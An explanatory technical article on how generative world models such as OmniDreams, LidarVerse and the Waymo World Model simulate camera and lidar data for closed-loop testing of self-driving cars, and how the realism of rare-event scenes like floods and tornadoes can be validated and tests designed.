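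HelloWorld, which generates seven camera views, saves more computation by letting only neighbouring cameras exchange information. Its developers added these connections after the model had learned from single-camera video and set their initial output to zero, so the connections changed nothing at first and the model could begin to use them gradually. This is meant to protect what the model has learned from general video.

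Apollo World extends the exchange to lidar. Each piece of camera or lidar data has a label giving the sensor's viewing direction, so the model can match the part of an image that shows a van with the laser pulses sent in the same direction.

### Turning lidar into an image

A video model works with grids of pixels, whereas a lidar returns a cloud of points. A spinning lidar fires its pulses in a regular pattern, so a developer can arrange its measurements in a grid too, which makes the two easier to combine. This grid, called a range image, has one row for each vertical angle and one column for each horizontal angle, and each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

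Che, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Into the LidarVerse*, use range images in LidarVerse, an NVIDIA model that generates only lidar. To turn a pixel back into a 3D point, they combine its distance r with its horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ:

x = r cos φ cos θ

y = r cos φ sin θ

z = r sin φ

If a pulse goes straight ahead at two degrees below the horizontal and returns from 30 metres away, the point lies 29.98 metres in front of the sensor and 1.05 metres below it.

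The range image from the top lidar in Waymo's public research dataset has 64 rows and 2,650 columns, according to *CrossLiDAR* (2026). Neighbouring columns are therefore about 0.14 degrees apart, or 7 centimetres at 30 metres. A person at that distance would be only a few columns wide, so a small number of wrong pixels could change whether the software detects the person.

Many pulses never come back, such as those that go into the sky, so LidarVerse adds a second value to each pixel to record whether there was a return. Sensor2Sensor uses four values: the distance, the strength of the returning light, how much the pulse was stretched, and whether anything returned.

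In a range image, one pixel may fall on the edge of a parked van and the next on a wall ten metres behind it. Ordinary image models tend to blend neighbouring pixels, which is harmless for colours but here would create points in the empty air between the van and the wall. Che and colleagues replaced this blending with a form of attention that learns which neighbours belong together.

Developers also differ in when they generate the lidar. Baidu generates it together with the camera images, while HelloWorld generates the camera images first and derives the lidar from them. Deriving the lidar from the images should help the sensors agree, but if the images show a pedestrian at the wrong distance, the lidar may repeat the mistake. This is a drawback for testing because a real robotaxi carries both sensors partly so that one can catch the other's errors.

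Sensor2Sensor, from Waymo researchers, also uses range images. The World Model may well do the same, but Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

### From whole clips to the next moment

OmniDreams, HelloWorld and LidarVerse all use diffusion, in which a network starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture or a lidar sweep remains.

A model that makes short films can do this for the whole clip at once, so the beginning can draw on the end, which helps keep the clip consistent. A closed-loop simulator can't work like that, because the end depends on decisions the car hasn't made yet. Its model has to be causal, so each frame can depend only on the past. It also has to be fast, and every diffusion step takes time.

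Che and colleagues started with a slow model that sees the whole clip and trained a faster one to imitate it, a method known as distillation. The faster model is causal, meaning it sees only the past, and it needs just four steps. HelloWorld's developers made their model causal from the start of its driving training and later cut the number of steps from 20 to 4. They acknowledge that published results don't establish that starting early is better than converting a finished model.

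To save more time, OmniDreams stores its intermediate calculations for earlier frames and reuses them. LidarVerse does this too, and unlike Genie 3, it also keeps a record of the 3D shape of the places it has generated. When the car returns to a corner after the recent frames have dropped out of memory, LidarVerse can look up where the walls were.

OmniDreams generates frames in batches of eight in its single-camera version and sixteen in its four-camera version. At 30 frames a second, the rate of NVIDIA's training videos, a batch of eight covers about a quarter of a second and a batch of sixteen about half a second. The simulator has to fix the car's path for the whole batch before the model draws it. A car going 25 miles an hour travels about six metres in half a second, so a decision to brake made after the path is fixed could take effect a few metres too late in the simulation.

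### Learning from its own mistakes

During ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next frame from real earlier frames. In use, it predicts from frames it generated, and the small errors in them can add up. Suppose a model moves the kerb outward by one millimetre in each lidar sweep. At ten sweeps a second, the lane would be 30 centimetres wider after half a minute, although no single sweep would look wrong.

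The common solution is to train the model on its own output. Wang and colleagues first trained Sensor2Sensor on real history, then had it generate a sequence for every clip in the training set. They trained it again with these flawed frames as the history and the real recording as the correct answer, so it learned to recover from its own errors. A single round was enough for good results on short sequences, but they still report drift in runs longer than about 30 seconds.

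HelloWorld and LidarVerse also train on their own output. HelloWorld's developers deliberately corrupt some of the earlier frames too. Baidu trains its traffic model in a similar way, because a simulated driver who is slightly off course at one moment starts the next from the wrong place.

In Sensor2Sensor, the correct answer comes from a real recording, and no fleet has recorded every disaster. A model that has learned to pull a scene back towards normal driving footage might also remove what is unusual about it, for example by slowly turning flood water into wet asphalt. None of these papers reports this happening, and giving the model the prompt at every step should help prevent it.

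### Sizes and speeds

OmniDreams and HelloWorld each have about two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Sensor2Sensor has about 250 million.

The single-camera version of OmniDreams produces 68 frames a second, more than twice as fast as real time, on one GB300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre chip. With four cameras, OmniDreams reaches up to 105 frames a second but needs 16 of these chips. LidarVerse produces 11 lidar sweeps a second on one older H100 chip, compared with 10 for the sensors it imitates.

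A test can run slower than real time, since simulated software can wait for its next picture. Speed matters mainly because it affects the cost of computing. If a simulator needed 16 chips to run in real time, a thousand rollouts of 30 seconds each would take 133 chip-hours. A company could easily afford that for one scenario, but the cost would be harder to justify for thousands of scenarios after every software update.

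### A flooded street, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know what the car does when it reaches a flooded residential street. Waymo hasn't published the steps its simulator follows, so this example combines those that NVIDIA and Baidu describe, with invented numbers.

The engineer takes the road layout from a log of a drive down the same street when it was dry. OmniDreams also needs a first camera image, so the engineer edits one from the log to add brown water and a floating sofa. The prompt might read: "Overcast afternoon. Still, muddy water covers the street from kerb to kerb. A sofa floats on the left."

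The simulator draws the layout for each camera, including the lane lines and kerbs that are now under water and a box for each parked car. The sofa should have a box too, unless the model has learned to generate it without one. The layout has no symbol for water, so the flood is described only in the prompt and shown only in the first image.

The model then generates the first batch of camera images and lidar sweeps. The lidar is harder because still water reflects light much as a mirror does, so most of a pulse that hits it at a shallow angle bounces away from the car and never returns. A correct range image would have a large hole where water covers the road, with a patch of valid pixels in the middle for the sofa. A model that has learned lidar mostly from dry streets might fill the hole with a flat, solid road. The video would still look right to a person, but the driving software would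 receive a point cloud with a drivable road in it.

The software receives this data and decides to brake. Say the car is travelling at 11 metres a second (about 25 miles an hour) and slows by 3 metres a second every second. During a batch of eight frames, or 0.267 seconds, it moves forward by

11 × 0.267 − ½ × 3 × 0.267² ≈ 2.8 metres.

The simulator puts the car in its new position. The traffic model moves the van behind the car, and the van may also slow down. The simulator draws a new layout from the car's new position, and the model generates the next eight frames from that layout, the prompt and the frames it has already made. The sofa should look the same but be 2.8 metres closer. The software then decides again, and the cycle repeats about 112 times in a 30-second rollout.

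If the software doesn't brake, the car drives into the water. On a real street, deep water would slow the car and might stall it or lift it off the road. In the simulator, the car's position comes from a separate calculation based on its steering, throttle and brakes. Unless that calculation includes the water's depth and drag, the simulated car will continue at 25 miles an hour, and the model will generate convincing pictures of it doing so.

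## Checking whether a generated scene is realistic enough to test with

A generated video of a car driving through deep water at 25 miles an hour can look convincing and still be wrong. Engineers can find such mistakes in scenes of ordinary driving by recreating a real drive in the simulator and comparing the two, but they can't make that comparison for an event that no car has recorded.

Engineers can measure an older simulator's sim-to-real gap against recorded data. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a generative world model's gap is immeasurable, because the model "synthesizes futures for which no recording exists to validate against". That goes a little too far, because engineers can still measure parts of the gap, or measure it on similar events. It is much less clear how far those measurements apply to a tornado.

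### Three ways to get a flood wrong

The simulated sensor data may be wrong, as when the lidar shows solid road in place of deep water.

Objects and water may also move wrongly. The sofa might drift against the current, or the water might fail to slow the car down.

Other road users in the scene may behave unrealistically. If every simulated driver behind the Waymo brakes in time, the test won't show that stopping suddenly at the water's edge can cause a rear-end crash.

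A scene can be right in one of these respects and badly wrong in another, and most available checks cover only one or two of them.

### Similarity scores for video and lidar

The usual score for generated video is the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD. A neural network turns every clip into a list of numbers that describes its content and motion. A program then compares the lists from a set of real clips with those from a set of generated clips:

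FVD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the real and generated clips, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary together within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better, and identical sets score zero.

The formula needs a large set of real clips, which nobody has for a car driving near a tornado. Comparing the generated clip with clips of ordinary driving doesn't help either, because even a perfectly realistic tornado would score badly for being unlike them.

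This already happens with rain and darkness. *Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo and Google DeepMind, generated new versions of logged scenes with an older video model that produced images of only 128 by 128 pixels. The FVD was about 40 when the model kept the original weather and time of day, 151 when it added rain and 493 when it changed the scenes to night, although the videos looked about equally realistic. Rain and night were relatively rare in the study's data.

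FVD also did not reflect a serious error. When the team stopped giving the model the positions of other road users, the model put cars in the wrong places, yet the score improved very slightly, to 39.

Lidar has its own similarity scores. For *Apollo World*, Baidu generated point clouds for 200 scenes that it had kept out of training and compared each with the real one from the same moment. One score, the Chamfer distance, is roughly the average distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. It was 0.33 metres for the fast version of the model and 0.28 metres for a slower one. The score is a useful check on ordinary streets, but the average can hide a large error on one small object, such as a child at the kerb.

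Baidu's pictures also show a simulated street in heavy rain where the wet road returns few laser pulses, as standing water should. So a model can learn something about how water affects lidar. But Baidu gives no measurement for this example, and wet roads are much easier to find in driving logs than flooded ones.

Scores from short clips can also overstate how realistic a longer scene will be. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the FVD of 20-second rollouts worsened from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five, even though NVIDIA had trained the model to stay stable for longer. This matters for rare-event tests because the most important moment may come near the end.

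### Running the same software on real and generated scenes

For testing, how the driving software responds to a scene matters more than how the scene looks to a person. One way to check a generated scene is to run the same perception software, which detects and locates objects, on a real recording and a generated copy of it. If the software finds a cyclist in the same place in both, the copy is realistic enough to test how it detects and locates that cyclist.

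NVIDIA ran part of this check, using existing software to find vehicles and lane lines in OmniDreams videos. The final model's lane-detection score was 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for an intermediate version. Such scores help developers choose between versions of a simulator, but to measure the sim-to-real gap, they would also need the score on the matching real footage.

Wang and colleagues compared driving plans based on real and generated video. They used a planner, a neural network that turns video into a path for the car. They collected ten planned paths from the real video of a scene and ten from the generated video, then calculated the distance between the two groups.

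To test whether that distance could be due to chance, they shuffled the 20 paths into two random groups, measured the distance again, and repeated this 1,000 times. A scene failed if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger distance than the original grouping. The table shows the results for 5,000 scenes.

| Generated version | FVD | Scenes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real video | 39.9 | 69.6% |
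| Positions of other road users withheld | 39.0 | 55.3% |
| Rain | 151.3 | 69.3% |
| Night | 493.4 | 67.7% |

The planning test detects the misplaced cars that FVD misses, and it doesn't penalise a scene just for being dark. The pass rate is not especially good, though, since about 95% of scenes should have passed if the real and generated videos were interchangeable for the planner. With only ten paths per video, a pass also doesn't prove that the planner treats the two alike.

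The test also assumes that a car's behaviour depends mainly on the road layout and traffic, and little on weather or lighting. That is reasonable for a light shower, but a car should drive differently in a flood. A planner that took the same path through deep water as on the dry street would still pass the test.

The video model in this study was much weaker than the Waymo World Model, so its pass rate is weak evidence of how the newer system would do. But Waymo's researchers know how to run such a test, and the company could publish the result for the World Model.

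### Whether the scene responds correctly to the car

In closed-loop simulation, the generated scene has to follow the car's commands. Oefinger and colleagues tested whether two public driving models, Vista and Epona, do this. They took 400 clips from a public dataset and commanded a manoeuvre in each, such as a curve to the left. Another neural network then estimated from the generated video what the car had done.

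Vista had the better FVD, 151 against Epona's 159, but it was worse at following commands. Its video matched the commanded manoeuvre in 33% of cases, compared with 54% for Epona. Random guessing would give 12.5%. On average, Vista's car was 4.6 metres from the commanded path and Epona's was 2.4 metres from it. The average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona.

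Both models were poor at starting and stopping. That is a serious weakness in a simulator for rare events, because braking to a stop is often the right response.

Two models with similar FVDs are thin evidence that realistic appearance and correct movement don't always go together, but a larger comparison also suggests this. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 400 samples. Half came from internet videos from around the world, some showing floods, sandstorms and heavy snow at night. The other half came from driving datasets and included a path for the simulated car to follow.

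Each model generated videos from one real image and a description of the scene. Zhou and colleagues scored the videos for appearance, consistency and plausible movement, including whether any road user vanished for no reason. Videos from general models looked better than those from models specialised for driving, but they broke the laws of physics and their movement was less realistic.

Waymo adapted a general model to driving, clearly to get both advantages. DrivingGen appeared a month before Waymo's announcement, so it can't show whether Waymo succeeded.

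Its movement score is also less useful for rare events because it rewards smooth, comfortable driving and penalizes sharp turns and sudden changes in acceleration. A correctly simulated emergency swerve could therefore score worse than a car driving smoothly into an obstacle.

Oefinger and colleagues suggest that commands can go wrong partly because driving logs only show what happened after the actions that the recorded drivers chose, and those drivers rarely did anything reckless. If the tested software does something that hardly any of them did, such as driving into deep water, the model has few examples of what happens next. The simulation is therefore least reliable when the software makes a bad mistake, which is what the test is supposed to find.

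### How often other drivers brake

Even if each simulated driver behaves plausibly, the simulator can get the frequency of different behaviours wrong. Suppose the car ahead brakes in 10% of real encounters of a certain kind but in only 1% of simulated ones. Every rollout might look fine, but the simulator would still make the situation seem much safer than it is.

Realism is difficult to measure because each real encounter happened only once. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each model two seconds of real driving video and having it generate 16 possible futures. Software then measures quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, both in each generated future and in the real one.

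If the model's odds are right, the real outcome is like a seventeenth draw from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to land in any of the 17 positions when all the outcomes are sorted by size. The chance that it comes first or last, outside the range of all 16 generated futures, is

2 / 17 ≈ 11.8%.

One encounter proves nothing, but the 11.8% applies to every encounter, so Liu and colleagues could pool 200 of them.

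All eleven models tested were overconfident. The real outcome fell outside the generated range in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one example, chosen to illustrate the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 generated futures. Driving models did not reliably do better than general ones, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

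The Waymo World Model was not among the eleven. Waymo lets engineers set the behaviour of other road users directly, which avoids part of the problem, because an engineer who wants the car ahead to brake can make it brake. But the engineer is then choosing how likely the braking is, and someone has to check that choice too.

Baidu's results show how much this choice matters. Its tests on busy scenes could make the simulated road users more or less aggressive. They collided with the tested car in 2.1% of cases on the most cautious setting, 3.8% on the normal setting and 15.6% on the most aggressive one. All three settings might be useful for testing, but their collision rates are weak evidence of how often the car would collide on a real street until someone shows which setting resembles real drivers.

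Baidu also compared its reactive traffic with open-loop replay of the other road users. The share of ordinary scenes that ended without a collision was 92.3% with replay and 98.9% with reactive traffic. In scenes with recorded traffic conflicts, it rose from 0% to 93.7%. Many of the replay collisions were presumably artificial, because replayed drivers don't react. Still, a higher collision-free rate isn't evidence of realism, because unrealistically polite drivers would raise it too.

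### The argument over ground truth

These problems came up publicly in February 2026, shortly after Waymo's announcement. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, objected to the reliance on synthetic data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Engineers use "ground truth" to mean a trusted record of what really happened.

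Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety agency, called the use of simulated data to both build and validate world models "the ultimate in hubris" and predicted that it would lead to deaths. This criticism only partly applies to Waymo's model, which learned from real video and presumably from real driving logs. It applies more when generated data are the only evidence that a rare scene is realistic.

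Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, had an answer to Koopman's question, at least for ordinary driving. It reported a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains how the company calculates the score. Waabi records a real drive and builds a digital twin of it, a detailed copy of the road, the weather and the other road users. The same version of the driving software then drives in the simulator, starting from the same situation. This produces two paths, one real and one simulated, and the score is

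realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100.

This is a good test because an error in the sensor data, the vehicle's movement or other people's behaviour can change the path. Urtasun also explains why comparing matching drives is better than comparing overall statistics. A simulator could produce the right number of hard braking events for the wrong reason. The car might brake for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for pieces of tyre on the real road.

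The percentage is hard to interpret, though. If "relative" means relative to the distance driven, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres off, half the width of a lane, and still score 99.7%. That error wouldn't matter on an empty motorway, but it could determine whether the truck hits a parked fire engine or narrowly misses it.

Urtasun's five published examples are all routine maneuvers: changing lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder, taking an exit, letting other vehicles merge, overtaking a slow truck, and moving over for merging traffic. Their scores range from 99.0% to 99.8%. Urtasun describes the tests as extensive but doesn't say how many there were.

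Waymo didn't offer a comparable figure. According to Axios, Waymo said internal benchmarks showed that its world model "embodies the highest level of realism to date". It also pointed to its safety record over 127 million rider-only miles, in which its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have had.

Waymo's safety record is evidence about how safe its cars are, but it doesn't show that the simulator is realistic. A company could have safe cars and a poor simulator if it did its real-world testing carefully. The miles behind the record also include few or none of the events the World Model is supposed to add. The internal benchmarks might well be enough to answer Koopman's question, but nobody outside the company can check them.

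### Why 99.7% on a motorway says little about a tornado

An average over test scenes predicts how well the simulator will do on similar scenes. A simulator that left out wind could still score 99.7% on scenes with calm weather. None of Waabi's five examples involves wind strong enough to push a truck sideways or dust thick enough to scatter laser pulses.

Running more lane-change tests makes the average for lane changes more precise but adds no information about wind or dust. Similarity scores and Baidu's lidar measurements have the same limitation. They can show that a simulator is bad, since one that gets ordinary streets wrong is unlikely to get tornadoes right, but a good result on ordinary streets doesn't show that a simulated tornado is realistic.

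NVIDIA's closed-loop comparison has a similar limit, because it checks one simulator against another rather than against real driving. NVIDIA ran four versions of driving software through 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator. The four versions ranked in the same order in both simulators by number of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world when comparing driving software.

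Agreement with NuRec is limited evidence of realism because NuRec is also a simulator. NVIDIA argues that NuRec closely matches reality near the recorded route, and it counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of that route. Rare events often take the car further away. Three of the four versions tested were the same software with four, two and one cameras, and they ranked in that order. Any simulator in which extra cameras help would probably have ranked those three correctly.

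### Predicting first and staging the event afterwards

The most encouraging evidence comes from tabletop robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Veo 2, a general video model, could predict how well a robot would do. The Google DeepMind team adapted the model to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as it moved. They then ran different versions of the robot's control software in the generated video and on real robots, with more than 1,600 real trials in all.

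They compared eight versions in familiar conditions on tasks such as putting fruit into a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulated results ranked the versions accurately and correlated strongly with the real results.

To create unfamiliar conditions, the team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. The toys and objects were not in the robot software's training data. After generating the videos, the researchers recreated the edited scenes on a real table.

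For the version that had done best in familiar conditions, the simulation correctly predicted that a soft toy would reduce the success rate the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That figure comes from only a handful of conditions, so it could easily have been higher or lower.

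The simulation also revealed some dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers repeated these scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

So a general video model can predict failures in situations new to the software under test. This supports Waymo's approach more directly than any similarity score does, although the study used a different model and a much slower machine.

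The robot simulation's limits also matter for cars. It consistently predicted lower success rates than the real ones, so it was better at ranking software than at estimating actual failure rates. In one video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the robot was handling another. A similar object on a simulated road could make the car brake, and an engineer would have to work out whether the driving software or the simulator was at fault.

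Waymo could copy the design for some of its 14 demonstration scenes. On its private test track, it could park a truck facing the wrong way, tie furniture badly onto a car's roof, or send out someone in a T-rex costume. If engineers generated each scene before staging it, they could compare the car's simulated and real paths, as Waabi does. They can't stage a tornado, but they could test parts of one, for example by blowing dust in front of the lidar. This could reveal errors in the simulated dust, though not in how the parts of the tornado work together.

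### Hiding an event from the model

Engineers can also use a recorded event to stand in for an unrecorded one. They choose an event the fleet has encountered several times, remove every example of it from the training data, and have the model generate it. Then they compare the result with the removed recordings.

With a model like Waymo's, they can probably remove the examples only from post-training, because repeating Genie 3's pre-training without, say, horses would be very expensive. This is less of a problem for lidar, because a model post-trained without lidar recordings of horses would have learned about horses only from video, as it presumably did about elephants. Waymo could then check the generated point clouds of horses against real ones.

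If the model simulated horses and several other hidden events well, there would be good reason to trust its simulation of an elephant. A tornado would still require more extrapolation, because it changes the light, the air and the movement of almost everything in the scene. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a test of this kind.

Dashcam footage offers some ground truth for events that no robotaxi has recorded. When Waymo converts such footage into sensor data, engineers can check the generated front view against the video and see what the other drivers did, but they have no recorded lidar to check the distances against.

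Engineers could also give the model the first few seconds of a dashcam video of a flood, have it generate 16 endings, and see where the real ending falls among them, as Liu and colleagues did with ordinary driving. This test needs many clips, but only one real ending for each. Engineers would have to make sure that the videos were not in Genie 3's training data, or the model might already have learned how they end.

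### What regulators ask of a simulator

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lets a manufacturer use virtual tests as safety evidence if it can show that its simulation tools are credible. UN guidelines on assessing automated driving take the same approach. Under both, credibility depends on five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the particular purpose. The manufacturer must also document the simulator's limitations and compare its results with physical tests.

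Under these rules, a manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible for each kind of scenario it is used to test. Evidence that it is credible for motorway lane changes might not justify using it for floods. The rules also require comparison with physical tests, which is a problem for events that no robotaxi has recorded. The EU regulation doesn't cover Waymo's American service, and US manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval in advance.

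As of July 2026, according to Oefinger and colleagues, the established procedures for validating simulators all assumed a conventional, physics-based simulator, and nobody had applied one to a generative world model. They propose five levels of evidence for such models:

- **L0:** the scene looks plausible.
- **L1:** the scene responds to the car's actions.
- **L2:** the developer states the conditions and length of run for which the responses are valid, and the simulator refuses anything outside them.
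- **L3:** engineers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the driving software.
- **L4:** good results in simulation go with good results on the road, within the stated conditions.

A test result counts as safety evidence only at L4. The scenes in Waymo's February videos look plausible, and some respond to different driving inputs, so on public evidence the World Model reaches L1 at most. Waymo may have better evidence internally.

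The L2 requirement that a simulator refuse scenes unlike its training data is awkward for rare events, because Waymo promotes the World Model for its ability to generate scenes unlike anything its fleet has recorded. Genie 3's training videos probably include tornadoes, which would put a tornado's appearance within the training data, but not its lidar returns or its effect on a car. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that reliable general methods for detecting unfamiliar scenes don't exist yet, so for now a simulator could generate a tornado far beyond what it can simulate reliably without anyone getting a warning.

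## Designing a rare-event test, running it and judging the result

Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, engineers have to decide which events to simulate. Someone typing prompts will soon think of an elephant but may never think of a person jumping out of the back of a delivery truck. Waymo doesn't appear to have said how it chooses events for the World Model, but it has described how it chose tests for an older programme.

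### Where candidate events come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios that Waymo ran before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user causes an emergency, for example by running a red light. The team listed kinds of road user, manoeuvres and road features, combined them systematically, and dropped the combinations that could not lead to a conflict. They then looked for missing types of crash by checking the remaining combinations against police databases, dashcam footage and studies of ordinary people driving.

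A new city brings new hazards. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so the team added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd in front of the car. Engineers could also use flood maps and records of deer collisions to design scenarios for local weather and wildlife.

Hazard analysis starts from the car's own tasks. An engineer takes one task, such as judging whether the road ahead is drivable, and asks how it could go wrong. For example, still water leaves a gap in a point cloud, and the software might mistake that gap for ordinary road. This possible error is a reason to test a flood even if no incident report mentions one.

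Near misses can reveal cases that the other methods overlooked. When a test driver takes over from the software, Waymo can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions of this kind and found that the existing test set did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in an unusual way. Engineers can also replay a near miss with changes, as they did in Carcraft.

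### Searching for failures automatically

Software can look for dangerous situations too. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that looks for the most likely chain of events that ends in a failure. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the program looks for the failure with the largest value of

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

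Suppose one crash happens only if a car cuts in (1 chance in 100) and then brakes hard (1 in 50), so its probability is 1 in 5,000. If another crash depends on a single event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the program should report the first crash because it is more likely. The program learns to find such chains of events by reinforcement learning. It tries many chains and receives rewards for likely steps and for reaching a failure.

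Lee tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. Lee also describes a version that finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help engineers check whether a software update has made anything worse.

The search tends to find crashes that the tested car could not have avoided, and to find the same few types repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced both problems by building driving knowledge into the search.

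Because the search looks for anything that makes the car fail, it could give engineers a long list of the generative simulator's own mistakes, such as objects that appear out of nowhere. The method also needs a probability for each step, and for rare events those probabilities may be little more than guesses.

*StressDream* (2026) presents another approach, which steers a video world model towards failures that an engineer describes in words, with a constraint to keep the video plausible. This can reveal a possible failure, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

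### Language models that propose crashes

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used two language models to write test scenarios for CARLA, the hand-built simulator. One model wrote the positions and speeds of the vehicles around the tested car. When the search stopped making progress, a more capable model reviewed the results and suggested a new direction. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision.

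A high crash rate is easy to achieve by creating hopeless situations, so the researchers also estimated how many collisions the car could have avoided. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in its last two seconds, the car had either five metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 20 metres a second (45 mph), that is about 32 metres. By this measure, 60% of the collisions were avoidable on average, but the figure was 40% in one set-up and 80% in the other. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault.

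Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead make a fair chance for the tested car part of the test's definition. The other driver must create the danger, and the tested car must have a legitimate response once it can observe the danger. A language model turns a written description into formal rules for each road user, and software checks the rules before any scene is generated. From written descriptions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the researchers' data could represent.

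Automated search helps find problems, but software versions are hard to compare if the test set changes every time. Waymo therefore used a fixed set for its collision-avoidance tests and used other methods to look for unknown problems. When a search or a road test revealed something new, engineers could add it to the fixed set.

### Ranking the candidates

These methods can produce far more events than a company can test thoroughly. A simple way to rank the events is to multiply each one's exposure rate by the chance of serious harm if the car responds badly, then by the share of that harm that a good response would prevent. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

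| Event | Times per billion miles | Chance of serious harm | Preventable share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded street | 200 | 2% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Furniture falling from the car ahead | 500 | 1% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Tornado nearby | 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 0.03 |
| Elephant on the road | 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0.0009 |

Nobody knows most of these numbers precisely, but even large errors would not change how the first two rank against the last two. Floods, for example, would still rank well above tornadoes if they were ten times rarer than the table shows.

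The score doesn't account for events that affect many cars at once. One storm can flood dozens of streets on the same evening, and if every car runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake. That is a reason to move floods and power cuts higher on the list.

Waymo's older programme limited its test set by the last criterion, whether the car can do anything. Kusano and colleagues avoided running large numbers of scenarios that an attentive driver would always handle or could never survive unharmed, since these don't distinguish good driving from bad. To check this, they varied a simulated human driver's response time in fixed steps. If the driver's crash rate in a group of scenarios hardly changed, they added more scenarios to the group.

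### Elephants and badly parked cars

The ranking places ordinary hazards in unusual combinations above the striking scenes in Waymo's videos. The 46 vehicles that left parking spots or driveways in unusual ways support this, because Waymo's test set still lacked versions of this everyday manoeuvre after more than a decade of testing. The evidence is one-sided, though, because the review covered only conflicts with other road users and could not have shown whether the test set lacked floods.

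A few tests with a simulated elephant are still worthwhile because they show whether the car stops for a large moving object it can't identify, which would also matter for an escaped horse or a carnival float. But engineers learn most of this from the first few tests. They would probably learn less from a thousand more than from a thousand combinations of rain, glare, a parked van and a cyclist.

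### From one flood to 270 tests

Suppose the engineers choose the flooded street. A single rollout shows what the car does in one flood, so they vary the conditions:

- **Depth:** 2, 8, 15, 30 or 60 centimetres
- **Speed limit:** 25, 35 or 45 mph
- **Light:** day, dusk or night
- **Traffic behind:** none, a car two seconds back, or a truck half a second back
- **Edge of the water:** visible from 80 metres or from 30

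This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. If the engineers run each one five times, because generated scenes and simulated drivers vary between runs, they need 1,350 rollouts. Repeating these on ten streets raises the total to 13,500, slightly more than Waymo's test set for San Francisco and Phoenix. If each rollout covers 30 seconds of driving, the full set would take 1,800 chip-hours on NVIDIA's four-camera simulator.

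Kusano and colleagues call this growth "parameter explosion". They dealt with it by choosing representative scenarios, reasoning that some details don't matter. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five.

Engineers can also choose combinations so that every pair of values appears together in at least one scene. The flood then needs only 15 scenes, because the 5 depths and 3 speed limits form 15 pairs, no two conditions form more, and the remaining pairs fit into the same scenes. But speed limit, light and traffic have 27 combinations, so the 15 scenes miss at least 12 of them. One of those might be the truck following closely on a fast road at night. A reasonable compromise is to run the 15 scenes first and then add many variations around any failure or narrow escape.

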